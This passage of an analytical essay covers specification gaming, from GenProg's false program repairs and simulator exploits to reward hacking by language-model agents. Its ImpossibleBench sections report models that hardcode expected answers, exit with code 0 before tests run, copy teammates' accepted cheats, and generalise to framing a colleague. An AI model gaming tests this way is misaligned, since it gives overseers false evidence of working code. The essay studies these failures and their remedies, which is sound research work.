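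To see what a patch does in this model, suppose a lens has three qualities that matter equally: sharpness, thinness and ease of manufacture. Every *w* and *r* is 1, *λ* is 0.5, and there are 90 units of effort to divide. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so the best split gives each quality effort in proportion to the square of its weight.

| | Ideal | Only sharpness measured | Sharpness and thinness measured |
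|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on sharpness | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Effort on thinness | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Effort on ease of manufacture | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Total quality | 16.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |

Measuring thinness makes the lens better overall but harder to manufacture, because some of the effort that now goes into thinness would otherwise have gone into ease of manufacture, which nobody measures. Wang and Huang compare this to whack-a-mole, but their model covers only one period, so they don't prove anything about a long series of patches.

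Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which dimensions will get too much effort, but it doesn't work in general. The index is the system's weight for a dimension divided by the designer's. If *r* for sharpness were 0.9 in the middle column, the index would be 0.95, which they take to mean too little effort. But sharpness would get about 58 units, almost twice the ideal, because the split depends on all the weights together. The main theorem doesn't rely on the index.

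The result does not apply if the evaluation covers every dimension, and it weakens if effort on a measured dimension also improves unmeasured ones. It also assumes that measured dimensions are measured correctly. That assumption fits the fragile lens reasonably well, but not the carbon atoms, whose energy the physicists' model calculated incorrectly. An evolutionary algorithm has access to the designer's aims only through the score, which corresponds to *λ* = 1. Unmeasured qualities then get no effort, and any that turn out well do so by luck or because they help with something measured.

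Wang and Huang adapt their model from economics research on employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They cite no work on evolutionary computation, so their idea that patches move the problem elsewhere counts as a rediscovery.

### Letting people choose the parents

Another remedy is interactive evolution, in which a user's choices replace the written score. The biologist Richard Dawkins described an early example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program drew branching figures, then drew mutated copies of whichever one the user liked. Sims bred computer graphics in a similar way in 1991.

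If a user ranks the candidates, selection can draw on knowledge that nobody has put into words. Offshore's *Solving geologic problems with interactive inversion* applies this method to geology. The program turns each candidate into an image or animation, and the user's ranking replaces the fitness score. A geologist can rank a pile of many-sided rocks last without explaining what is wrong with it. The algorithm needs almost no other change.

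But people get tired, which Lehman names as the reason interactive evolution is hard to scale up. Someone who watched all 300 of Sims's creatures for ten seconds each would need 50 minutes per generation, or about 83 hours for 100 generations. Sims thought this would take too much patience, and suggested running several evolutions automatically and then choosing which results to start new ones from. Another response is to share the work among many people, as the website Picbreeder does with evolved pictures.

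Another approach is to train a surrogate model on the user's judgements of some candidates and use it to score the rest. This saves a lot of work, but it brings back an automatic score, and evolution may find candidates that score well on the model but that the user would not rate highly.

### Learning a reward function from preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a very similar arrangement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train an agent for tasks whose goals are hard to write down.

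| | Interactive evolution with a surrogate | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Some of the current candidates | Two clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long |
| What the person does | Picks, ranks or rates them | Picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them |
| What the computer learns | A model that predicts the person's judgement | A reward function that predicts the person's choice |
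| How behaviour improves | Selection and mutation in a population | Reinforcement learning in one agent |

The reward function assigns a number to every moment of a clip, and the sum is the clip's score. If two clips have scores A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is *e*^A / (*e*^A + *e*^B). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84%. Training adjusts the reward function to make its predictions fit the answers as well as possible. Meanwhile, the agent keeps learning from the current reward function, and people keep judging new clips.

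People needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward, although each result with human answers comes from a single run. On Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

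The method also worked for a goal with no existing score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright each time. Krcah had trouble writing a score for a jump, and writing one for a backflip would be even harder, but people can recognize a backflip by watching.

The agent could exploit the learned reward function too. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley went on and on. The reward function had been learned from clips of a beginner's play and was unreliable for the agent's later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

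This is a form of patching, because each new comparison can correct how the score treats something the agent has recently started doing. It is much quicker than rewriting a fitness function by hand, and the person doesn't have to work out what went wrong. But the person can correct only what is visible in the clip. Someone comparing pictures of two lenses would not see which one is more sensitive to manufacturing errors.

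Christiano and colleagues knew of interactive evolution when they wrote the 2017 paper, so the general idea counts as inherited. They cite four works on optimising with human preferences outside reinforcement learning, and three of these are about interactive evolution: one on Picbreeder, one on a system for breeding Super Mario players, and a 2006 paper by Machwe and Parmee on adding machine learning to an interactive design program.

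The algorithm itself has a different origin. Christiano and colleagues say it follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors on learning from preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also traces the wider family of methods to preference-based reinforcement learning. Marc Schoenauer, who co-authored both Akrour papers, had seen a standard geological score reward piles of impossible rocks more than a decade earlier. That is a personal link between the two fields, but it doesn't show that the algorithm came from evolutionary computation.

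## Automated program repair and the count of false fixes

Most stories of evolution gaming a score don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the runs that went as planned. Automated program repair, in which one program fixes bugs in another, is an exception. In 2012 the creators of GenProg, a repair tool based on evolution, reported results on 105 bugs and released the patches, so other researchers could check how many of the reported fixes were real.

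### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg dates from 2009 and works on programs written in the language C. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests. The program passes some of them, which represent behaviour to keep, and fails at least one, which exposes the bug.
2. GenProg runs the tests and notes which statements execute during the failing ones. It will make its changes there.
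3. It creates a population of random patches. A patch can delete code or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program, but GenProg never writes new code.
4. It applies each patch and runs the tests. The patch's fitness is a weighted sum of the tests passed.
5. It selects, recombines and mutates patches to make the next generation, as a genetic algorithm does.
6. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out. It then removes unneeded edits, since genetic programming tends to accumulate useless code.

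GenProg gives its highest score to any patch that passes every test and treats such a patch as correct, as *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) points out. In the keynote *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, describes an early case in which this assumption failed. Attackers could take over a small web server by sending it a malicious POST request. Browsers use POST requests to submit forms, and GenProg fixed the vulnerability by removing the server's POST feature.

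The table shows how this could happen, using made-up weights.

| | Unpatched | POST removed | Bug repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests of other features, 1 point each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test that the attack fails, 10 points | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Total with a sixth test, a legitimate POST request, 1 point | 6 | 15 | 16 |

The two patches receive the same fitness score on the original tests, and deleting the feature is easier. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test produced a good repair.

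### Loopholes in the tests

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. As in Holland's example, their tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list.

In another project, the tests compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the file and printed nothing, which the comparison counted as a match. According to Lehman and colleagues, the other candidates then got perfect scores too, because the file was missing for all of them. In a different case, a limit on processor time was meant to catch infinite loops, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

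Weimer also lists programs that used up memory until the operating system shut GenProg down, and programs that emailed developers so often that Amazon, which hosted the experiments, sent a warning about spam. Neither behaviour would obviously raise a score, so these were probably side effects of random changes to the code rather than exploits.

### Two correct repairs out of 55

In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of the 105 bugs at a cost of $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches to see whether each was *plausible* and whether it was *correct*. A patch is plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it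 removes the defect.

Qi and colleagues checked plausibility by applying the patches, running the programs on the test inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. They then studied each plausible patch in context and compared it with the developers' fix to judge whether it was correct. For every patch they judged incorrect, they have a test that the patch fails.

They did the same for RSRepair, which uses random search instead of evolution, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. The last column is for Kali, their own tool, which can only remove functionality.

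| Number of bugs | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| With a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| With a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

GenProg's 55 repairs therefore consist of 2 correct ones, 16 that were plausible but wrong, and 37 that weren't even plausible.

The 37 should have failed the existing tests, but the software that ran the tests didn't detect the failures. All came from two programs, the image library libtiff and the programming language php. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, not whether its output was correct.

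The php developers had written their test script in php, and GenProg ran that script on the version of php it had just patched, so a patch could interfere with its own test. GenProg also discarded the part of the test result that recorded crashes, so a patch that made php crash could pass. Weimer had described this mistake in the 2013 keynote and asked who would be responsible for such an error at a company.

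The other 16 were failures of the test suites. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, or as a single instruction to leave a function or the program early. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. One patch removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and reopened a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to handle ordinary files.

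Most of the buggy programs failed only one test, so a partial repair scored no higher than the original program and selection could not favor it. This may be why RSRepair, which does not use evolution, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the false repairs, which helps anyone who would have installed them, but didn't make GenProg any better at repairing programs. Either GenProg couldn't build the correct patches, or its search was too weak to find them.

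There are two reasons for caution about these figures. Qi and colleagues classed 36 of the 105 "bugs" as deliberate changes to what a program did, so 105 is too large a denominator for a repair rate. Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of Qi's co-authors, had also built competing repair tools, and they credit one of these with correct patches for 14 of the same bugs. But the patches and the tests that expose them are public, so readers don't have to trust their judgement.

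### Kali as a control

Kali can only force a condition to be always true or always false, insert a return statement, or delete a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements, which gives fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug and usually takes tens of minutes.

This crude tool matched or beat the other three on the number of plausible patches and the number of correct ones. Two of its three correct patches deleted an if statement, as the developers' own fixes had.

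Kali is most useful as a control. If deleting code is enough to pass a test suite, passing that suite is poor evidence of a repair. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) includes a Java version of Kali to detect weak test suites, and remarks that Kali is "clearly not a 'program repair' technique". *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) says that code-removal patches can also alert developers to errors in the tests, or to tests that pass and fail unpredictably.

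The Java study also shows that the problem extended beyond one list of C bugs. Its three tools, Nopol and versions of GenProg and Kali, found test-passing patches for 47 bugs. According to *ARJA* (2017), which describes a later repair tool, manual checks confirmed correct repairs for nine of them. Le, Thung and colleagues found that tools that construct patches by symbolic reasoning about the program, without evolution, also produce false fixes.

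### Tests the search never saw

Judging patches by hand is slow and open to dispute. In a 2015 study, Smith and colleagues, including GenProg co-developer Claire Le Goues, checked patches automatically with two test suites. GenProg worked with one suite, and the researchers withheld the other until it had finished. A patch that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones has *overfitted*, a machine learning term for a solution that fits its training examples too closely to work on new ones.

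The programs were students' solutions to six small homework assignments, each of which the instructor had solved in 13 to 24 lines of code. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and software generated most of the other to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution.

GenProg found a patch that passed all the visible tests for 466 of 778 buggy versions. The median patch passed 75% of the hidden tests. More visible tests led to better patches, but if a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was more likely to break something than to improve the program.

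Smith and colleagues also examined the students' own final versions. The novices overfitted to the tests too, and the tools did no worse than they did. Novices are a low bar, but the result suggests that people also write code just to satisfy a test.

These programs are far smaller than php. A patch that fails even one test is wrong, so passing 75% of the hidden tests doesn't mean that 75% of patches are correct.

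### How GenProg's creators responded

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective published twelve years after the keynote, GenProg's four original authors accept that tests are only a partial specification. They defend GenProg mainly as a demonstration that real programs could be repaired automatically at all. They don't discuss the 2015 re-analysis directly, but two of their arguments are relevant to it.

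Requiring a patch to match the developers' fix is probably too strict. GenProg once repaired the directory server openldap by removing a loop. The removal limited a certain tag to values up to 127. The developers' fix had no such limit, but openldap uses only 30 tags, so in practice the two versions behave identically.

Deleting a feature is sometimes acceptable. In a simulated attack on a web server, a GenProg patch closed a security hole but also disabled one rare kind of text replacement. Across 12,000 recorded real PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. If nobody is available to fix a serious hole, losing a rarely used function may be a good trade.

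Both arguments are reasonable, but neither justifies the count of 55 fixes. Qi and colleagues had a failing test for each patch they called wrong, so they were not just penalising unfamiliar code. And people may use a feature every day even if the tests barely cover it, as with gzip.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to check the output instead of a sign that usually accompanies good output. Software engineers call whatever decides the right answer an *oracle*. A stronger oracle for sorting would check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. For any test, Weimer suggests asking whether a program that is empty, never stops, or always crashes could pass it.

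Hidden tests reveal overfitting only while the search has no access to their results. If a developer keeps rerunning GenProg until a patch passes the hidden suite, that suite has become part of the fitness function. Comparing a patched program with the old one on generated tests can show that the patch changed behaviour that used to be right, but somebody still has to supply the right answers for inputs the old program got wrong. Smith and colleagues found that GenProg's patches overfitted much more when it used the generated tests than when it used the instructor's.

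Researchers can also forbid certain behaviours. Lehman and colleagues say that this, or a revised fitness function, eventually ended the cheating in the cases they collected. Blocking access to the answer file doesn't rule out any correct repairs, since none needs to delete it. A ban on deleting code would have prevented most of GenProg's false fixes, but also two of Kali's three correct ones. Screening finished patches is more selective. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) describes a method that blocked 56.3% of the incorrect patches in a set of 139 without blocking any correct ones.

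Human review helps only if the reviewers look for the right thing. In one study, developers answered questions about code that included GenProg patches, and the researchers concluded that the patches were easy to maintain. Qi and colleagues point out that the patches were wrong, and that the study doesn't indicate whether any of the developers noticed. Le Goues and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2024 study, in which correct suggestions helped people debug much more than overfitted ones hurt.

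### Language models and impossible tests

Language models that write code now face the same kind of test suites. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems by Zhong and colleagues, measures how often these models cheat. Each problem has a visible test with a wrong expected answer, so correct code fails it. In program repair terms, every plausible solution is incorrect, so researchers can identify most cheats without judging each program by hand.

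Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on 103 such problems. Their set-up allowed the model to write in the expected answers or to exit with code 0, the signal libtiff's scripts had accepted, before any test ran. The instructions hinted at these tricks. Not every run learned to cheat, but those that did were cheating almost 100% of the time by the end of training.

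The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where they could frame a colleague. This didn't happen when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. GenProg's false fixes have no similar effect, since a patch that deletes a feature from php doesn't affect how GenProg repairs the next program.

### Cheating among 20,111 agents

Cheating can also spread between models without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave ImpossibleBench problems to agents, language models that could read and write files, run the visible tests and submit code. Their instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents.

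In many of them, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. These are some of the results for the model used in most of the experiments, gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
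| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test would accept.

Vaid considers two explanations for the spread, and both probably contribute. An accepted cheat may serve as permission, which fits the effect of a single sentence about acceptance. It may also show agents a method that works, which fits the fact that many of them copied rejected cheats.

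In evolution, rejecting a cheat tends to remove it from the population, but here a rejected cheat stayed in the record, where other agents could read it and write their own versions.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, each able to see the code of six neighbours, with one planted cheater. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the result depends heavily on the task.

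Warnings were much less effective when the record labeled a cheat as accepted. In teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

The headline number of agents overstates how broad the evidence is. About 16,000 of the agents were the same model, the total counts each agent once per round, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The rates also can't be compared directly with GenProg's, because an agent on ImpossibleBench has no honest way to pass, while a repair tool may miss an honest fix that exists.

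### Plausible and correct in the newer work

Separating plausible patches from correct ones shows how much of a tool's success comes from weak tests. Le Goues and colleagues note that machine learning researchers also use tests to evaluate repairs made in response to bug reports. Such a score counts plausible patches at best. It is an upper limit on the number of correct patches only if the tests are right and the software that runs them works. In GenProg's evaluation, that software did not work properly for 37 bugs.

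ImpossibleBench uses tasks that a model can't pass honestly, so no one has to judge whether a passing solution is correct. This measures cheating efficiently, but it can't show what share of a model's passing solutions to ordinary problems are wrong. Someone still has to check those with hidden tests, as Smith and colleagues did, or by hand, as Qi and colleagues did.

Vaid cites Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking but no work on program repair, and Jose and Stastny's review of related work doesn't mention program repair either. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Smith and colleagues had used hidden tests to expose overfitting in 2015, so judging by the citations, Vaid rediscovered this remedy.

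## Solutions that exploit the simulator or the hardware

A fitness score comes from running a candidate on a system such as a physics simulator, a game, a chip or mathematical software. The system's designers usually think about the parts that resemble the real task, but selection favours anything that raises the score, including exploiting a rounding error as well as evolving a better leg.

Sims's falling creatures obeyed the laws of physics and really did move fast, so the fault was in the score. In most of the cases below, the score measured roughly the right thing, but the system that computed it went wrong.

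### Errors in simulated physics

When Sims evolved swimming creatures, his simulator advanced in small time steps and at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for ordinary movements, but errors built up in fast ones. Some creatures swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

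A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows where such free energy comes from. In reality its energy would stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 1% over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy almost triples over the same 100 steps.

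Sims's jumpers benefited from a different bug, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked two corners of its body together in a certain way.

Nick Cheney and his co-workers evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the correction then pushed them out with a force the robot did not have to generate. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum robot size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

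In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, and a good solution stopped the aircraft without putting too much force on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Some of them produced a force too large for the program to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does. Because zero force counted as no stress, some of the most violent landings received perfect scores.

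Feldt was suspicious because the problem had seemed hard. He checked the evolutionary algorithm, found no fault, and then looked for one in the simulator. The experience led him to propose using evolution to find bugs in software. Lehman and colleagues report that this work was later regarded as an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

### Bugs in games

Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away, and it won many games by making such a move immediately. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The exploit worked only because the other programs stored the whole board. Against an opponent that stored a list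 of moves instead, it would have wasted a turn.

A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and the network exploited two bugs. In the first, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and scores points for the kill without losing a life, so it can repeat this until the game reaches its time limit. The second bug was previously unknown. After a particular sequence of moves, the first level ends but the next one doesn't begin, and the platforms blink while the player rapidly gains points. This raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

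Atari scores are a common benchmark for comparing learning algorithms. A reader who saw only the score would have mistaken it for a fortyfold improvement at playing Q\*bert.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Testing candidate solutions on real hardware avoids simulator bugs. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be rewired by software. He loaded each candidate onto the chip and measured how the circuit behaved.

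The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), it had no clock and no external components. This made the task difficult because the tones repeat every thousandth and every ten-thousandth of a second, while a logic cell responds within nanoseconds. An engineer would normally count clock ticks between one wave and the next.

The genetic algorithm itself was conventional. McDaniel, in slides also titled *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, lists its settings:

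- The population had 50 genotypes of 1,800 bits each. The circuit occupied a square of 10 by 10 cells, so 18 bits configured each cell.
- The best genotype passed unchanged into the next generation.
- Selection for the other 49 places depended on rank, and the best genotype could expect twice as many offspring as the median one.
- Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and an average of 2.7 bits per genotype mutated.

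After 5,000 generations the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly. Thompson then held cells at a constant value to find out which ones the circuit needed. Many made no difference, but a few mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the working part of the circuit. Lehman and colleagues attribute these cells' influence to some kind of electromagnetic coupling, which a designer would not have thought of using.

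The circuit also depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Chips of the same model are interchangeable only when designers use them as intended, with a clock that gives every signal time to settle. Without such a clock, tiny differences in delay between cells can change what a circuit does. Those differences stayed the same from one generation to the next, so an evolving circuit could rely on them as safely as on the chip's official design.

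This would be a serious fault in a product, but it was closer to the purpose of Thompson's experiment, which was to let evolution explore designs beyond conventional methods. He describes the result as highly efficient. It used about 100 cells for a task where engineers would have wanted extra parts.

### The evolved radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. They supplied transistors and programmable switches but no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set an oscillator's timing. One evolved circuit produced the right kind of output without oscillating by itself. It worked as a radio receiver, with the circuit board's metal tracks acting as an aerial that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory and the transistors amplifying them.

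Part of the problem was a badly chosen fitness function, which measured the output but not where the oscillation came from. But no one could have found the loophole by reading the fitness function, because it also depended on the circuit amplifying signals from computers in the same room.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve. A robot evolved in simulation can use only the sensors and signals that a programmer has included. Their physical circuit acquired a sensor that nobody had designed, for a signal that nobody knew was relevant. This also makes physical evolution hard to control, because the designer can't list everything in a room that a circuit might respond to.

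### An antenna that worked in space

Strange-looking solutions are not always exploits. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved a small antenna for the three satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006. It looks like a paper clip bent out of shape. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the first design no longer met the requirements, and the team evolved a replacement in about a month.

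Software scored the candidate antennas by calculating the electromagnetic fields around their wires. The team then built antennas and measured them in a shielded chamber. Hornby, Globus and colleagues report in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2006) that a pair of evolved antennas on a model of the spacecraft reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design.

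This antenna kept working after the conditions that had been constant during its evolution changed, as it went from simulation to real metal, from one copy to several, and from the laboratory to orbit. The chip and the radio had passed physical tests in every generation, yet the chip failed as soon as its surroundings changed. A physical test alone is therefore not enough, and a useful check is to test an evolved solution under conditions that were absent during its evolution.

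### Noise and the reality gap

The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller moves from a simulator to a physical robot. Ordinary inaccuracies in the simulator cause some of this loss, but evolution makes it worse because the candidates that score highest include those that benefit from the simulator's errors.

Making a simulator more accurate is slow and expensive, and some inaccuracy always remains. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey added random noise to the simulator instead. They evolved controllers under different levels of simulated noise to make a small two-wheeled robot avoid obstacles or seek light, then ran them on the real robot. Controllers transferred very well when the simulated noise was about as strong as the noise in the real sensors and motors. Too much noise can also be a problem, because evolution may find behaviours that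 depend on it.

Two years later Jakobi extended this into a method for building "minimal simulations". *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) summarises his rule: completely randomise every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality, and slightly randomise every aspect that does. A minimal simulation can be crude, and therefore fast, because it has to be right only about the few interactions that the behaviour needs. In one of Jakobi's examples, a robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and then had to turn towards that side at a junction. The simulator needed a rough model of walls and lights, but not realistic values for everything that happened in between, as long as those values kept changing.

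Randomising the simulator works because an exploit then has to score well in many versions of it to spread. If an exploit scores *E* when a quirk is present and nothing otherwise, while a solution that does the task always scores *H*, the exploit has the higher average only when the quirk is present in more than a fraction *H*/*E* of the trials. With *E* at 100 and *H* at 60, an exploit whose quirk is present in half the trials averages 50, which is less than the 60 scored by the solution that does the task.

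By this formula, averaging would have removed the advantage of the Q\*bert exploit only if the bug had been absent from more than 97% of the trials, since *H* was about 24,000 and *E* nearly a million. Scoring each candidate by its worst trial is safer, because a single trial without the quirk removes the exploit's advantage. However, this method also penalises good solutions that are unlucky once.

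Randomising the simulator doesn't stop evolution from exploiting a quirk that every version shares. Varying the weight of Feldt's aircraft would not have removed the overflow, since the same code stored the force each time. Evolution stops relying on a feature only if the designer varies it, whether on suspicion or by accident. For hardware, the equivalent of randomising is to score each circuit on several chips at several temperatures.

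### Testing a few candidates on the real robot

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux take a different approach in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). They argue that high scores in simulation often conflict with success in reality, because the most efficient solutions exploit things that the simulator models badly. They therefore treat transfer as a goal of its own:

1. Evolve controllers in simulation as usual.
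2. Now and then, run one on the physical robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from the simulated behaviour.
3. Use these measurements to train a surrogate model that predicts the difference for controllers nobody has tested on the robot.
4. Select for a high simulated score and a small predicted difference, keeping a range of compromises between the two.

Selection steers the search towards behaviours that the simulator models accurately, without changing the simulator. For a wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk, about ten physical experiments were enough to find efficient controllers that transferred well from simulation.

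Unlike Jakobi's method, this one doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with the simulator. A twitch that gains free energy would behave differently on the robot than in simulation, and the surrogate would learn to predict a large difference for similar twitches. But the surrogate learns from very few tests, so it can be wrong about kinds of behaviour they didn't cover. The method also gives up good behaviours that the simulator models inaccurately. And it needs a physical version that is safe to run, which would have been a problem for Feldt's aircraft but wasn't for a small robot.

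### Domain randomization

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), a team mostly from OpenAI, trained a neural network to find an object on a table from a single camera image, for use on a real robot. They trained it only on simulated images that were not meant to look realistic. Each image had random colours or patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly different camera position and up to ten other objects on the table. They hoped that with enough variety in training, real images would be just one more variation to the network.

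In Jakobi's terms, an object's shape and size have a basis in reality, but its colour does not. The colour changed in every image, so the network had to rely on shape and size.

On 480 real photographs, the trained networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the most accurate ones picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Tobin and colleagues also left out parts of the randomisation to see which mattered. These are the average errors on real images, in centimetres:

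| Training images | Object alone | With other objects nearby | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise in the images | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera always in the same place | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects on the table | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The last row fits Jakobi's reasoning well. If the training images never contain a second object, a network can succeed by finding whatever is on the table, and the mistake goes unnoticed until a second object appears. Accuracy also fell significantly with fewer than 1,000 surface textures. Even with full randomisation, the error was larger on real images than on simulated ones, where it was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

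Tobin and colleagues use the evolutionary roboticists' term "reality gap" in the first line of their abstract, and they credit several earlier researchers with randomising simulators. But their 54 references don't include any work by Jakobi or by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux. Judging by its citations, the paper rediscovered a twenty-year-old idea. Seven months later, *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, which Tobin also led, traced the method back to Jakobi's 1997 work. Both are robotics papers, so they are evidence of how the idea reached machine learning in general, but only indirect evidence of how it reached alignment research.

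### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm that uses a language model to mutate programs. The model receives some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions of them. A scoring program, usually supplied by the user, then determines which versions to build on. Mathematicians often call this scoring program a verifier.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most involved finding an object with some extreme property, such as an arrangement in which as many equal spheres as possible touch a central one. In their standard method, each evolved program searched for the best object it could find in a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and received that object's score. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved several. In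 eleven dimensions, for example, it raised the largest known number of touching spheres from 592 to 593.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of solutions. On the first problem they tried, it could propose any mathematical function, and the verifier estimated the necessary integrals numerically. It always eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the errors in those estimates and got an impossibly high score. Sims had the same kind of problem with Euler's method. The team would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed size, whose integrals a program can compute by adding up rectangles.

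Another exploit came from the way the verifier joined points on a graph. The problem is to find the lowest triangle density (the share of possible triangles that are present) that a large network can have at a given link density (the share of possible links that are present). AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each of which gives one point on a graph of triangle density against link density. The verifier joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave a better score for a smaller area under the lines.

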